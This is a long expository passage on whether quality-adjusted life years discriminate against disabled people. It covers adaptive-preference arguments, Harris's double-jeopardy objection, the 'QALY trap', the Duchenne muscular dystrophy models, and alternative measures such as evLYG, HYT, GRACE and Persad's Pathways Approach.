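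Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, reject four interpretations of the claim that disability is typically bad for people. They go less far than Barnes, because they call most disabilities neutral in only one sense and think that no simple generalisation holds in others. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, adds that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference supports blanket distrust of what disabled people say about their lives.

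The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if disability is only a difference, it may be hard to explain why causing it is wrong. Barnes, in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, answers that they misconstrue what the view commits her to. Causing disability could be wrong partly because the transition is hard. Losing the use of one's legs can be terrible even if life some years later is as good as before.

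People disabled from birth raise a separate problem for the critics, because adaptation is a response to a change. A woman born deaf never lost her hearing or lowered her hopes of keeping it. Critics can reply that people also form preferences without ever having had the alternative, as a girl might if she grows up where no girls go to school. So critics can't claim that the deaf woman has resigned herself to a loss, but they can still claim that she doesn't know what she is missing.

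In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) takes that second charge seriously. He thinks a woman born deaf has authority on whether she is happy and values being deaf, but much less on whether she would have been better off hearing, because she has never heard. A hearing man has the same trouble judging whether he would have been worse off deaf. This matters for quality weights because a time trade-off requires her to make that comparison, while a question about her mood or life satisfaction does not.

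Doubts about adaptation also apply to nondisabled people's ratings. Marsh points out that nondisabled people adapt through the same psychological processes, and that people are not clearly happier than they were a century ago despite longer lives and more wealth. If adaptation is a reason to lower a disabled woman's satisfaction rating from 7 out of 10 to 6, it is also a reason to lower her nondisabled neighbour's from 7.5 to 6.5, and the gap between them stays the same. A critic could answer that disabled people have more to adapt to, so their ratings need a larger correction. But to work out how much larger, the critic would need to know how bad disability is, which the ratings were meant to help establish.

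Barnes has two further arguments that Marsh finds less convincing. The first is that a sceptic could use the charge of adaptive preference just as easily to dismiss the happiness of gay people or women. Marsh replies that the sceptic can use it only where she has other reasons to think a condition bad. The second is that majorities have so often misjudged minorities that they should now trust what minorities say about their own wellbeing. Marsh replies that this would also require trusting hermits who say they lose nothing by living without other people, and many who trust disabled people would not believe the hermits.

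Marsh also warns that disabled people do not all agree. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, who has depression and osteoarthritis, wrote that his disabilities would not be good "in any sense" even in a society without stigma. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, although the survey's title describes a "happy majority". Anyone who trusts favourable testimony because it comes from experience has to trust this testimony too. That is another reason to collect separate ratings for each condition.

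Social barriers make the dispute harder to settle. Many philosophers ask whether a disability would still be bad for someone in a society that treated disabled people justly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can imagine many such societies, and that a disability might be harmful in some but not others. A health service can avoid this problem, since it needs to know how people fare in the society they live in.

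### When the condition changes what a person values

So far both sides have treated one party as the better judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that either party can judge for both. Some experiences teach people things that no description could have taught them, and some also change what they care about most. Having a child may do both. Paul was writing about personal choices, and argued that people can't make such a choice rationally by imagining how the outcome would feel to them. Applied to health states, the argument runs as follows:

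1. A person who has not lived with a condition may be unable to know what living with it is like.
2. Living with it may also change her values.
3. Before it begins, she judges the condition by values she may later give up.
4. Afterwards, she judges it by values that the condition helped to create.
5. So neither judgment comes from a neutral standpoint.

Suppose a climber correctly predicts that paraplegia would halve what she gets from physical achievement and reduce what she gets from relationships by 5%. Before the injury, physical achievement makes up 60% of what matters to her and relationships 40%, so she would give life with paraplegia a weight of 1 − (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.68. Ten years later, physical achievement makes up 10% and relationships 90%, so she gives the same life a weight of 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.905.

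She made no factual mistake at either time, so better information would not have closed this gap. This limits the compromise in which the public sets priorities and patients supply facts, because living with a condition can change priorities too. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, similarly argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and good for her from the standpoint of another.

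The argument applies only to experiences that transform people. Moderate asthma may not change someone's values, and in that case a wrong forecast of life with it is an error rather than the result of a change in values. The lack of a neutral standpoint also does not make every standpoint equally good. Years of neglect can change what a person values too, but few people would conclude that the person's resulting contentment is as sound a judgment as any other.

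### Three cases

Three hypothetical people each rate their lives highly. A woman has had paraplegia for ten years. A man born deaf uses sign language, has a job he likes and does not wish he could hear. A man with cerebral palsy has lived since childhood in an institution where staff leave him in bed most of the day, and he says he is content.

Many people would accept the first two ratings but not take the third as a sign that all is well. A useful criterion would explain the difference without starting from a view about whether disability is bad. The tests that philosophers have proposed give these results:

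| Test | Acquired paraplegia | Deafness from birth | Neglectful care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the preference change without the person noticing? | Reliable if she chose new goals deliberately | No earlier preference to compare | No earlier preference to compare |
| Nussbaum: does the person prefer to go without a central good? | Depends on whether the good is walking or getting about | Depends on whether the good is hearing or communicating | Unreliable |
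| Barnes: does the preference result from a social wrong? | Reliable | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Begon: did the person have the central opportunities when forming the preference? | Reliable if she has a wheelchair and accessible surroundings | Reliable if he has had suitable schooling and work | Unreliable |

Elster's test cannot distinguish the deaf man from the man in the institution, because neither has known anything else. Nussbaum's test does distinguish them, but its result for the deaf man depends on how one describes the good he lacks, and people who disagree about disability will disagree about that description too.

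Barnes separates facts about who a person is, such as her sexuality or disability, from what others have wrongly done to her. This distinction fits all three cases. But it has to apply to what a person now values, not to how she came to value it. Otherwise, a woman paralysed by a drunk driver would be a less reliable judge of paraplegia than one who fell off a ladder. Begon also objects that some conditions, such as chronic pain, remove central opportunities without anyone having done wrong.

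Begon's own test is whether people have had the central opportunities, even if they then reject them. This avoids much of the circularity in Nussbaum's account, but it still requires a list of central opportunities. Begon argues that being able to use one's senses need not mean using all five, so a deaf man lacks nothing on the list. Someone who thinks hearing is essential would distrust his valuation under the same test.

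A test that assumes less is to see what happens to contentment when people's options grow. If people are content to go without something because they have been deprived, they should become less content once they have had a real chance of it. If their contentment comes from skills and new goals, it should last. The man in the institution could spend two months in a flat with good support and then say, away from the staff, what he thinks of his old life. The deaf man can't try out hearing in the same way, but researchers could compare deaf people who had good schooling and work with those who did not. If the first group is just as content to be deaf, deprivation is a poor explanation of their contentment. The woman with paraplegia has already lived without it, and researchers could ask whether people like her value their lives less, or more, once they have accessible homes and jobs.

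This comparison has its own weaknesses. A man who has spent forty years in an institution may find a flat frightening and want to go back, and two months may be too short for him to learn what living there is like. Leaving could also change his values, and then his later judgment would not be neutral either. Someone whose pain no treatment relieves may have no alternative to try.

Even a rating that passes every test does not settle what a person is owed. Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests from those that are a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may have judged her own interests correctly, but she is still entitled to enough food. Likewise, the man in the institution may be reporting his feelings accurately, which is a reason to think that more years of life would be worth a lot to him,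 but not a reason to leave his care as it is. Yet if a health service used his rating of 0.9 as a quality weight, better care could gain him at most 0.1 QALYs a year. At £30,000 per QALY, the service could justify spending no more than £3,000 a year to end the neglect, and that limit would be even lower if he had adapted better and rated his life higher.

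## Whether quality weights discriminate against disabled people

The £3,000 limit on ending the man's neglect follows from arithmetic that applies to every condition. The higher people rate life with a condition, the less a health service appears to gain by removing it.

Suppose the public gives a condition a quality weight of 0.6 and people living with it give it 0.85. One treatment adds ten years of life without changing the condition. Another cures the condition for ten years in someone who would have lived that long anyway. Each costs £120,000, and the health service pays up to an illustrative £50,000 per QALY.

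| | Public's weight (0.6) | First-hand weight (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years with the condition | 6 QALYs at £20,000 each | 8.5 QALYs at about £14,100 each |
| A cure that lasts ten years | 4 QALYs at £30,000 each | 1.5 QALYs at £80,000 each |

The service covers both treatments if it uses the public's weight. If it switches to the first-hand weight, it still covers the life extension, which was already cheap enough, but it drops the cure, because patients' reports that their lives are good reduce the cure's measured benefit.

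At other prices, people with the condition would gain if the service used their own valuation. If the life-extending treatment cost £400,000, it would cost about £66,700 per QALY with the public's weight and £47,100 with the first-hand one, so the service would cover it only if it used the first-hand weight. If both treatments cost £120,000, the service would cover both at any weight from 0.24 to 0.76. It would refuse the life extension below that range and the cure above it.

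### Double jeopardy

Most critics have worried about how quality weights affect decisions about extending life. The philosopher John Harris gave the best-known version of their objection in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). He accepted that QALYs are useful for choosing between treatments for one patient, who may well prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But he objected to using them to choose between patients, because someone who prefers the healthy year for herself has not agreed that a doctor should save a healthier stranger instead of her.

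He imagined an accident victim who will survive with paraplegia if doctors treat him, and a rival patient whose treatment would bring about five years of perfect health. Both want to live, but the rival may offer more QALYs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each person's life matters as much as anyone else's.
2. So people who want to go on living have an equal claim to life-saving treatment, however good their health will be afterwards.
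3. QALYs give a disabled person a weaker claim because of the disability.
4. She therefore suffers twice, once from the disability and again from her low priority when her life is in danger.
5. That is unjust.

The second step is the controversial one, and Harris applied it to length of life as well as quality. He would rather give six people one more year each than give a seventh person seven years. Many people who share his worry about disability will reject this, since the principle seems to imply that we should toss a coin between a patient who would live for forty years with a new heart and one who would live for a month. Harris allowed only that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having.

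Alan Williams, the economist whose work on QALYs Harris attacked, published a short response alongside the article. He held that an improvement in health should count as "of equal value, no matter who gets it". This conflicts with Harris's principle of equal concern for people whenever one person stands to gain more health than another.

Singer, McKie and colleagues gave the fullest reply in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995). They conceded that QALYs give lower priority to saving disabled people's lives, but pointed out that QALYs often favour disabled people when a treatment improves quality of life. Pomona College's class handout *QALY cases* (2015) sets out their examples. Karen has paraplegia and Lisa has a limp. Each has forty years to live and needs a $10,000 treatment. Karen's treatment would raise her quality weight from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of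 10 QALYs, and Lisa's would raise hers from 0.95 to 1, a gain of 2, so Karen gets priority. But if two people with the same conditions both need a heart transplant to live, the one with a limp gets priority, because she gains 38 QALYs and the one with paraplegia gains 20.

Karen's advantage depends on her low starting weight. If she rated her life at 0.9, no treatment could gain her more than 4 QALYs over the forty years. The transplant patient with paraplegia would do much better at that weight, with 36 QALYs against 38.

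To defend the transplant decision, Singer and colleagues argued that self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which patient they were, would choose to maximise QALYs. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that the argument works better as a calculation of expected value. Suppose one heart could give ten more years either to someone with the condition in the opening example or to someone in full health, and the person choosing the rule has an equal chance of being either:

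- Always treating the healthy patient: 0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs
- Tossing a coin, with the public's weight: 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 QALYs
- Tossing a coin, with the first-hand weight: 0.25 × 8.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.625 QALYs

A person behind the veil has a one-half chance of survival under either rule, so choosing to maximise QALYs does not lower that chance.

Harris answered in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995) that defenders of QALYs must believe that all lives differ subtly in value. He thought everyone has an equal interest in staying alive, so nobody behind the veil could think that one patient had more to lose. He also distrusted the veil because people behind it might choose something unjust, such as slavery.

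A simpler objection is that patients are not behind a veil. When a hospital switches from tossing a coin to maximising QALYs, the disabled patient's chance of getting the heart falls from one half to zero. Using a first-hand weight also reduces the rule's benefit behind the veil from 1 QALY per person to 0.375, which is a small gain to weigh against leaving one group with no chance.

Harris also objected that QALYs let small improvements for many people outweigh saving a few lives. He quoted a BBC estimate that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis or 266 through hip replacements. John Rawls, who made the veil famous, thought people behind it would choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would put dialysis first, because dying is worse than living with a bad hip. It doesn't help decide which of two patients should get a single heart, because one of them dies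 either way.

### The QALY trap

The philosopher Paul Menzel uses the term "QALY trap" for the conflict between cost-effectiveness analysis and the conviction that saving one person's life is worth as much as saving another's. Persad (2019), in *Considering Quality of Life while Repudiating Disability Injustice*, quotes his definition, and John, Millum and Wasserman, in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People With Disabilities*, also try to find a way out. If w is the quality weight of a condition, then:

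value of one more year with the condition = w

value of curing the condition for one year = 1 − w

The value of saving people with a condition (w) and the value of curing it (1 − w) always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Saving them counts as much as saving people in full health only if w is 1, and then a cure is worth nothing, however much a patient wants it.

Using the first-hand weight instead of the public's would reduce the disadvantage to people with the condition, but would not remove it. At £50,000 per QALY, the service could justify spending £500,000 on ten more years in full health. For ten more years with the condition, it could justify £300,000 using the public's weight and £425,000 using the first-hand weight. It could therefore justify a £450,000 treatment that gave ten more years in full health, but not one that gave ten more years with the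 condition. Any weight below 1 lowers the amount the service can justify spending to extend the lives of people with the condition, whether the weight comes from the public, patients or a computer model.

The size of the disadvantage also depends on whom disabled people are compared with, because most people are not in full health either. *The paradox of life extension with traditional cost effectiveness analysis*, a study of a muscle disease, uses 0.851 as the average weight for the US population. People who rate their lives at 0.85 have almost no disadvantage compared with the average American, but a 15% disadvantage compared with someone in perfect health, the standard analysts often use.

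Fairer quality weights also don't correct for differences in length of life. *Disability discrimination and patient sensitive health related quality of life* proposes a quality measure that would give disabled and nondisabled patients comparable value for treatment of illnesses unrelated to disability, but acknowledges that the measure doesn't address shorter lives. If a condition limits one patient to seven more years and another would live ten, the difference is still 3 QALYs even when every year has a weight of 1.

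The choice of valuation matters most when the public gives a health state a negative weight. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that extending life in such a state counts as a loss, although the people living in it usually consider their lives well worth living. A treatment that added ten years in the worst state in the Nigerian value set would yield −7.33 QALYs, so an analyst would have to advise against it even if it were free. If the weight came from people living in that state and was at all positive, the same treatment would count as a benefit.

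Whether the remaining disadvantage is discrimination depends on the definition. A quality weight applies to a health state, not to a group of people, so critics usually allege indirect discrimination. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines this as a policy that does not discriminate directly but burdens a group out of proportion to the benefits for everyone else. By that definition, the accuracy of the weight matters a great deal, because a service would struggle to justify a 40% disadvantage that rests partly on the public's mistaken forecasts. It could more easily justify a 15% disadvantage if patients themselves report a loss of that size, though Harris would reject that too.

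Persad tries to avoid the trap by asking what causes the loss of quality. He would ignore losses that result from other people's aversion or from discrimination whenever counting them would hurt disabled people. He would count losses that nobody can prevent, such as severe pain, and those that society could prevent only by treating others unjustly. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.15 loss in the first-hand weight comes from employers who won't hire people with the condition. Ten more years would then count as 9.5 QALYs. The cure could still count as 1.5, because ignoring the loss there would not help the patients. With two weights, the value of the cure no longer determines the value of the extra years, but a survey produces only one number, and someone would have to decide how much of the loss to attribute to employers. People in severe pain would also still have lower priority for life-saving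 care.

Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that every way out has a cost. They imagine a disease that will soon kill two young women, Alice and Beth, with resources to treat only one. Treatment would give Alice 45 years of life, but she would be blind. Beth could have either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and after careful thought she prefers the 35. Three judgments look reasonable:

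- Beth's 60 blind years are better than Alice's 45, because they are a larger benefit of the same kind.
- Beth's 35 sighted years are better than her 60 blind ones, because she prefers them and nobody else is affected.
- Alice's 45 blind years are better than Beth's 35 sighted ones, because only discrimination against blind people could justify choosing the shorter life.

Together they form a cycle, so a health service has to give one of them up. A service that uses QALYs gives up the last. With a weight of 0.5 for blindness, a figure Beckstead and Ord call common, the options are worth 30, 35 and 22.5 QALYs, so Beth gets her 35 years.

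Beth's preference implies a weight for blindness below 35 ÷ 60, or about 0.58. Someone who trusts first-hand valuations may suspect that she has misjudged blindness, as sighted people tend to, but Beckstead and Ord stipulate that she has looked into it. Better information would make such preferences rarer, though a well-informed person could still prefer the shorter life.

### The National Council on Disability and its critics

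*Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) made the dispute a matter of national policy in the United States. In it, the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the president and Congress, urged Congress to prohibit Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, from using QALYs. The council developed the report through a federally funded cooperative agreement with the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, a campaigning group. Staff of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network also contributed.

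The council found enough evidence of actual or potential discrimination "to warrant concern", but acknowledged that people disagree. Its evidence came from interviews, bioethicists' arguments, and cases of patients in other countries who could not get treatments. This evidence documents well why disabled people object to QALYs, but it does not measure how often QALYs disadvantage them.

Its main example concerns two patients, Connie and Bill. Each uses a wheelchair, has a quality weight of 0.5 and will die in four years without treatment. Connie's drug would let her live for 20 years at 0.5, a gain of 8 QALYs. Bill's would let him live for 20 years in full health, a gain of 18. If the drugs cost the same and the insurer can afford only one, it will choose Bill's.

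Bill's drug improves his health as well as extending his life, while Connie's only extends hers. Of his 18 QALYs, 2 come from better health during the four years he would have lived anyway. The other 16 come from 16 added years. Connie gains the same number of years, but they count for only 8 QALYs. If every added year counted fully, Bill would still lead by 18 to 16. With a first-hand weight of 0.85 for both patients, he would lead by 16.6 to 13.6. So most of the 10-QALY gap comes from the low weight, but part of it reflects a real benefit that Connie's drug lacks.

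The National Council on Disability also printed replies from defenders of QALYs, including Steve Pearson, president of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether American drug prices are reasonable. He told the council that "it doesn't matter where you start", because a treatment that raises quality by 0.1 counts the same for someone who starts at 0.3 as for someone who starts at 0.8. That is true of improvements in quality but not of life extension, where each added year is multiplied by the patient's quality weight.

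The bioethicist Greg Bognar replied that insurers use QALYs to choose treatments, not patients, and that everyone who needs a covered treatment gets it. This answers much of Harris's worry, since an insurer that covers heart transplants would cover them for people with paraplegia too. But the argument fails when a drug treats the disabling condition itself. The disability rights advocate Ari Ne'eman said the argument was like pointing out that people without cystic fibrosis can't get cystic fibrosis drugs either. The argument also doesn't apply to software that ranks individual patients, which would make the comparison Harris feared.

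Ne'eman recognised this dilemma too, telling the council that using the public's valuations would direct more money to relieving disability, while using disabled people's valuations would direct more to extending life. He preferred measures specific to a condition, such as lung function or pain scales. These avoid combining length and quality of life into one number, but an insurer that must choose between a lung drug and a pain drug still has to compare their benefits.

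ICER responded the day the report came out. It agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate, but said discarding measures of quality would mean rejecting patients' "lived experience". That defence would be stronger if patients supplied the weights, but 76% of studies use the general population's preferences, according to research the council cites.

ICER also objected that the council treated manufacturers' prices as fixed. In the opening example, if the service used the first-hand weight, it would cover the cure if the manufacturer cut the price from £120,000 to £75,000. A low QALY gain can therefore lead to a cheaper drug rather than a refusal. But patients bear the risk that the manufacturer won't agree, and the weight determines how large a cut the service has to demand.

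Some health economists think critics blame the public's values for a problem that lies in the questionnaires. Public values can be used without asking people to rate descriptions that make a disabled person's health sound bad. For the paraplegic man scored with the Nigerian table, for example, ten more years of life would be worth 4.5 or 7.8 QALYs to the same public, depending on how he read the mobility question. Better descriptions could remove a good deal of unfairness, but they would not change what people think of using a wheelchair. The council cites a British study in which 24% of respondents said that needing a wheelchair for the rest of their lives would be worse than death.

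### The evidence from Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles from early childhood, usually takes away the ability to walk by the early teens, and shortens life. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) modelled a hypothetical drug that delays progression and death, comparing five-year-olds who can walk with 13-year-olds who no longer can. At thresholds of $150,000 per QALY or more, the highest justifiable price was 98% lower for the older group. At thresholds of $100,000 or less, the drug was not cost-effective for the older group even if it were free and stopped the disease indefinitely.

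Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues wrote the conference version, *Ethical Implications of Quality-Adjusted Life Year Assessments for Patients with Disabilities*. Three of the four authors worked for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs and would gain from methods that justify higher prices. Sarepta also designed and funded *The paradox of life extension*, which separates the effect of living longer from the effect of slower decline. Both studies rebuilt a published model, so readers can check much of the arithmetic.

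The model, originally ICER's, gives patients a weight of 0.73 in the early walking stage, 0.64 in the late walking stage, 0.21 once they can no longer walk and 0.18 in the final stage. The drop from 0.64 to 0.21 is striking, because many boys who have just lost the ability to walk can still feed themselves, write and go to school. *The paradox of life extension with traditional cost effectiveness analysis* tested three imaginary drugs, each with a ten-year delay. These are the results for five-year-olds, with future costs and benefits discounted:

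| What the drug delays | QALYs gained | Change in other medical costs | Highest yearly price at $100,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression and death | 4.62 | +$81,317 | $18,911 |
| Progression only | 3.38 | −$109,694 | $29,338 |
| Death only, in the final stage | 0.88 | +$218,901 | −$6,506 |

The drug that only delays death has a negative price, so an insurer following the model would refuse it even if it were free. This is due to both the low quality weight and the cost of care. The drug adds about 4.9 discounted years, which at a weight of 0.18 come to 0.88 QALYs, worth $88,000 at $100,000 per QALY. Patients need $219,000 of medical care during those years. For the free drug to break even, the weight would have to be about 0.45. People in the final stage might well rate their lives that highly, and using their ratings would then reverse the decision. At $50,000 per QALY, the weight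 would have to be about 0.90, which is higher than the American average, so the cost of care would rule out the drug almost regardless of who rated the patients' lives.

The study also concludes that a drug is worth more if patients die sooner, because the drug that delays only progression has a higher yearly price than the one that delays both progression and death. Comparing yearly prices overstates the difference, since patients who live longer also take the drug for longer. Over the whole course of treatment, at $100,000 per QALY, the drug that delays only progression is worth about $448,000 and the one that delays both is worth about $381,000. At $200,000 per QALY, the first is worth about $786,000 and the second about $843,000, so the study's conclusion holds at the lower threshold but not in general.

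### Eleven published analyses

In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) compared disabled and nondisabled patients in five theoretical scenarios and found no systematic bias against the disabled group. The difference in QALYs gained depended on how much a treatment changed quality and length of life. They then looked for matching cases in published analyses of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of 11 cases, the disabled subgroup gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or received a treatment that was both better and cheaper than the alternative.

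This is good evidence against the claim that QALYs put disabled people at a disadvantage whatever the treatment. It is much weaker evidence about treatments that only extend life, where the objection is strongest. Treatments for rheumatoid arthritis mostly relieve pain and stiffness, and people in worse health have more room to improve, as Karen did. Treatments for diabetes and kidney disease can lengthen life, but they often also prevent complications, so a large gain in quality can hide a disadvantage in the value of the added years. The count of 9 in 11 does not separate the two effects. In that count, a lower cost per QALY is also a success for the disabled subgroup, even though it could come from savings on other care rather than a larger gain in health.

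Eleven analyses of three diseases are a small sample, and finding more would be difficult. The National Council on Disability cites a review of 200 cost-effectiveness studies, which found that only 19% reported any differences between subgroups of patients, mostly by age. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* treats disability discrimination as more a philosophical problem than a practical one. That may be right for arthritis, but the Duchenne model shows how the problem could become practical if a company develops a drug that keeps severely disabled people alive without making them less disabled. Analyzing a real drug of that kind, once with the public's weights and once with the patients' own, would be a better test than any of the eleven analyses.

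## Measures and laws that keep quality weights out of life extension

A payer can also avoid the problem by not multiplying added years of life by the patient's quality weight. Every added year then counts the same for people with and without disabilities, and the weight affects only the value of better health. Economists have designed measures that work this way, and American law pushes payers towards them.

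### Two measures that count added years equally

The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) gives the same weight to every year a treatment adds, whatever the patient's condition. Nord and colleagues proposed a weight of 1 in 1999, according to Healthcare Economist's *evLYG Explained* (2023). ICER introduced its own version in 2018 and uses a weight of 0.851, the average for American adults. In *Health Years in Total* (2020), Basu, Carlson and Veenstra proposed a measure of that name (HYT) because equal-value measures ignore improvements in quality of life during the added years.

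Suppose a patient would live T more years without a treatment. The treatment adds G years and changes her quality weight from w₀ to w₁. Leaving out discounting, her gain is:

QALYs = T × (w₁ − w₀) + G × w₁

evLYG = T × (w₁ − w₀) + G × 0.851

HYT = (T + G) × (w₁ − w₀) + G

If the treatment does not lengthen life, G is 0 and all three formulas give the same answer.

For example, a patient might have a quality weight of 0.6 and four years to live. One drug would give her five more years at 0.6. Another would also give her five more years, but would raise her weight to 0.8 for all nine years.

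| | Drug that only extends life | Drug that also improves it | Credit for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| evLYG | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.8 |
| HYT | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Under evLYG, the five added years score 4.26 whether she lives them at 0.6 or 0.8. evLYG therefore counts the better drug's improvement in quality only for the four years she would have lived anyway, while HYT counts it for all nine. The patient coalition PIPC also points out this omission in its briefing *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*.

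The omission matters most for patients who would otherwise die soon. Suppose one drug would give them nine years at a quality weight of 0.9, and another would give them ten years at 0.5. Every patient might prefer the first drug, but evLYG scores it at 7.66 and the second at 8.51. In *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024) cite a proof that valuing added years equally can lead a payer to choose a policy that everyone affected likes less. An added year of constant agony also counts as much as one in good health, even if the patient thinks it worse than being dead.

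HYT handles the choice between those two drugs better, but analysts have to assume a value for w₀ in years when the patient would otherwise be dead. HYT also assumes that people's preferences about length of life do not depend on how healthy they are, as Healthcare Economist explains, but someone in severe pain may care less about an extra year than someone who feels well.

In ICER's assessments of 32 treatments, evLYG was higher than the QALY gain for 66% and the same for the rest, with an average increase of 16%. Using evLYG instead of the QALY seldom changes a decision if a drug is already far too expensive or clearly good value. In *Demystifying ICER's Equal Value of Life Years Gained Metric*, O'Day and Mezzio found that evLYG made no material difference to any of six early assessments, although it roughly halved the cost per unit of benefit for a sickle cell treatment.

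The effect can be much larger for a drug that treats severely disabled people. In the Duchenne model, the drug that only delays death adds about 4.9 discounted years, which count as 0.88 QALYs but almost 4.2 evLYG. At $100,000 per unit, the evLYG gain is worth about $417,000. An insurer could pay for $219,000 of extra medical care and still justify spending nearly $200,000 on the drug, which the QALY calculation would reject even if it were free.

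Payers may respond by lowering their thresholds. In *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment*, Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), who all worked for ICER, estimate that $84,000 per unit of evLYG would match $100,000 per QALY. A payer that made this change would spend at most $84,000, instead of $100,000, on a treatment that relieves pain by the equivalent of one QALY without extending life. It would then be funding the equal treatment of added years partly by spending less on people with painful but non-fatal conditions.

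### When rescue and cure add up to more than a healthy year

With QALYs, the values of saving someone and of curing them always add up to 1 for each year of life gained. HYT raises the value of saving them to 1 without reducing the value of the cure, so the total can exceed 1. Suppose a man with a quality weight of 0.6 will die without a drug that would both save him and cure his condition. HYT counts each year he gains as 1 for survival plus 0.4 for the cure, or 1.4. A healthy man whose life a doctor saves gains 1 for each year. Both men end up alive and in full health, but treating the first man scores 40% more per year.

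With Nord's weight of 1, evLYG gives both men 1 a year if a single drug both saves and cures the disabled man. But if one treatment saves him and another cures him a month later, the total is again 1.4, because he would by then live those years even without the cure, so the cure adds a separate 0.4 a year. The score therefore depends on whether one product or two provide the same benefit.

A defender can reply that a score of 1.4 does not mean the disabled man's year is better than anyone else's. A payer may have one duty to save lives equally and another to relieve poor health, and funding this treatment fulfils both. The QALY avoids a total above 1 only by counting his rescue as 0.6, which is what critics objected to. An analyst could cap the total at 1, but then a drug that saved him without curing him would score as much as one that did both.

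Another reply is that these measures are for setting prices and coverage, not for choosing between two people in an emergency. ICER's *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) describes its purpose as supporting decisions about populations. This reply helps HYT less than it seems to, because the payer could still justify paying 40% more for a treatment that leaves its patients no better off than the healthy man.

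Lakdawalla and Doctor show that counting gains this way can also reverse the ranking of treatments. They compare existing care with two new therapies, Y and Z, over three periods. Z keeps slightly more patients alive than Y (99% against 90%), but their quality of life is worse in the middle period (0.5 against 0.9). The QALY figures here follow from the same data, and evLYG uses Nord's weight of 1.

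| | Y compared with existing care | Z compared with existing care | Z compared with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 2.29 | 2.13 | −0.16 |
| evLYG | 2.61 | 2.84 | −0.09 |
| HYT | 4.29 | 4.35 | −0.13 |

Under evLYG and HYT, Z looks better than Y when an analyst compares each with existing care, but worse when Y is already the standard treatment. Survival on existing care is so low that evLYG counts quality over only a few years in the first comparison. HYT also assigns both therapies more than four healthy years over three periods, which is more than any patient could live.

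Some economists conclude that payers should avoid both measures. *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, a published reply in defence of HYT, suggests that a measure that breaks the usual rules of rational choice may come closer to what patients want. That is possible, but an agency could still approve a drug one year and find the ranking reversed the next, and it would have to redo its old comparisons whenever standard treatment changed.

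Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE), which compares a patient's health after treatment with her health before the illness. In its simplest form, a woman with a long-standing weight of 0.6 who survives a new illness and returns to 0.6 gains 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 for each added year. This protects her while still valuing health states differently, so each year would count for only 0.5 if she survived at 0.3. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that GRACE avoids discrimination only under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. It also leaves the oddity about cures, because saving her and curing her disability would score 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

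### Asking what causes the loss

Persad gives the name Pathways Approach to the idea of leaving some losses out of quality weights because of what causes them. The approach distinguishes four sources of disadvantage:

| Source of the loss | Example | May a payer count it if that lowers disabled people's priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's private preferences | People won't date someone whose condition causes a strong body odour | No |
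| Unjust treatment | An employer illegally refuses to hire someone with a disability | No |
| Fair compromises over limited resources | A website that works for blind users is slower for some people with physical disabilities | Yes |
| The impairment itself | Severe pain or permanent unconsciousness | Yes |

Persad bases the treatment of private preferences on *Palmore v. Sidoti*, a 1984 child custody case. A mother had lost custody partly because other people's racial prejudice might harm a child living with a stepparent of another race. The Supreme Court accepted that the prejudice was real but held that the law could not give effect to it. Similarly, a payer deciding what another year of life is worth would ignore loneliness caused by other people's aversion, even where that aversion is morally acceptable, as a preference about whom to date may be.

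This approach avoids the implausible result that a year in a coma counts as much as any other. Persad rejects relying on population surveys because they do not examine the reasons behind people's answers, and instead wants testimony from people with the disability and advice from experts on what causes their disadvantages. Someone with paraplegia could report that she cannot get to work, and an expert could establish whether the cause is pain, an inaccessible station or an employer's prejudice.

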